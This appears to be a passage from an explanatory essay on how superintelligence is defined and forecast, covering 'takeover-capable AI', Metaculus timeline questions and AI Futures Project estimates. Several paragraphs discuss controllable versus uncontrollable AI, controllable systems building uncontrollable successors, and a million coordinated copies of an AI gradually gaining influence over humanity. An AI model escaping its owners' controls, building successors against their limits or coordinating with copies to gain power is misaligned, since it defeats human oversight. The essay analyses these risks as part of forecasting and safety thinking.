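The AI Futures Project has a separate name for a system of this type, "superintelligent AI researcher." Such a system is ahead of the best human researcher at an AI company by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher there. The definition doesn't require it to be good at anything else. The project's model converts research ability into general ability, but the project describes this conversion as very rough. The model therefore gives little evidence about how long a system could remain superhuman at AI research and ordinary at other work.

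The definition might not matter for long. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. The main designer of the first superintelligence would then be a machine that was not itself a superintelligence. This would reverse the usual order of the bootstrapping argument, in which people build the first superintelligence and machines take over afterwards.

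### "Overwhelming" superintelligence

Among systems that are good at nearly everything, outperforming any one person is very different from outperforming humanity as a whole. Some writers on AI risk have proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI far more capable than all of humanity, and would let others use "superintelligence" for weaker systems. People already use "superintelligence" loosely, and these writers think a clumsy new term is easier to keep precise than a popular old one.

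Others see no need to give up the word "superintelligence", because Bostrom's definition already excludes a system that is merely better than most people at a few tasks, a standard that even a pocket calculator might meet. But a second term is still needed, because a system could greatly exceed every individual at nearly everything and still lose a contest with a united humanity.

"Overwhelming" has its own problem, because whether an AI can overwhelm people depends on their defences as well as on its intelligence. Suppose an AI could defeat any one government but not ten working together. It would stop being overwhelming once the ten cooperated, even though the AI itself had not changed. A term such as "takeover-capable AI" makes this dependence clearer without implying that the AI must be superintelligent.

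For the bootstrapping argument, the most useful distinction is between an AI that people cannot control and a controllable one that could build an uncontrollable successor. The owners of a controllable AI can limit the chips it can use, inspect the code it writes and keep it from helping to train new models. These precautions would come too late for an AI that was already beyond their control.

How much the distinction between weaker and stronger superintelligences matters depends on whether the weaker can build the stronger. If it could do so within a year given enough chips, a single leak or reckless decision in a country with a weaker superintelligence could at any time lead to an overwhelming one. If it could not, people might live alongside weaker superintelligences for generations.

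AI would not necessarily be safe even if a superintelligence could not build others. A company might run a million copies of a weaker system, none of them dangerous alone, and the copies might gradually gain influence by being useful. If they coordinated well, it would make more sense to compare the whole group with humanity than one copy with one person. To be cautious, we should also count only the part of humanity that could coordinate a response. A definition of superintelligence that considers only individual systems would miss this danger, because it would classify the system the same way whether there were one copy or a million.

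### Different definitions give different dates

Forecasters have to choose definitions in advance, and their choices can move the expected date by years. The forecasting platform Metaculus has asked about three levels of AI. The table gives the forecasts from a 2026 snapshot.

| Level of AI | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
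| First general AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Superintelligent AI | 28.1 months after weakly general AI | 8.45 to 117 months after |

A typical college-educated person could meet the requirements for weakly general AI. An early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asked for a single system that could do four things:

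- pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it
- answer at least 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous sentences correctly
- outscore three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- learn to explore every room in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play

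The date depends on the task that is hardest for AI, because one system has to do all four. Excellent mathematical ability would not bring the date forward if the system still failed at the video game.

The requirements for the first general AI are stricter. According to Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, they include a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose the machine, expert knowledge of many fields, and the ability to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. This stricter definition of general AI adds more than three years to the median date. The model car might account for much of the difference, but it has little to do with whether a system can design its successor.

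The Metaculus question uses the seven-day rule for superintelligent AI. The system must match the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, including cooking, psychotherapy, professional sport and research worthy of a Nobel Prize. It may do these tasks itself or design other systems to do them, and the list of tasks includes AI design. A system that could not build other AIs would therefore fail this definition, though it might still meet Bostrom's. Someone who believes the first superintelligence will be unable to build others should expect a later date on Metaculus, or none, even if the system is superhuman at everything else.

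The dates are also hard to reconcile. Adding 28.1 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI, even though any system that meets the definition of superintelligence should be able to pass the tests for general AI. This may be partly because 357 people answered the superintelligence question and about 1,900 answered the one about general AI. Adding two medians also does not generally give the median of the total. Still, the mismatch is a good reason not to build a timeline from forecasts that use different definitions.

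Other forecasts differ by more. In February 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI was April 2033, while a page on Longterm Wiki gave May 2040 for "transformative AI", meaning AI that radically changes society. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

Definitions do not explain all the disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project both forecast when the first "automated coder" will arrive, and they define it the same way, as a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists their April 2026 medians as mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland.

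### How long could the gap last?

Forecasters also disagree about how soon superintelligence would follow weakly general AI. In July 2025, the combined forecast on Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) gave a 1.2% chance that superintelligence would arrive within about a day and a 12.1% chance that it would take more than 50 years. The middle half of the forecast ran from about eight months to ten years.

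If the gap is eight months, a government that prepares only for weakly general AI will have to start again almost immediately. If it is ten years, schools, courts and employers will have to adapt to the weaker systems, and exactly what those systems can do will matter a great deal.

In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, an AI that can do all AI research leads to superintelligence within months. In others, the feedback loop dies out, and superintelligence does not arrive until more computing power is available. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the automated coder and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years, which leaves a 40% chance that it would take longer or never arrive. His 30% and 60% figures are higher than the model's results under his assumptions, partly because the model leaves out automated chip production.

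The project has since lowered the probability it gives to very short gaps. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) allows for the time developers need to retrain their models, which slows the later stages. One of its authors also worried about unknown steps that AI researchers could complete only one after another, so in a quarter of his simulations he required at least six months between the automated coder and an AI that matches the best human experts.

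These newer forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. They don't account for a company or government forbidding a superintelligence to build a successor. If that happened, the gap between one level and the next could last as long as the ban.
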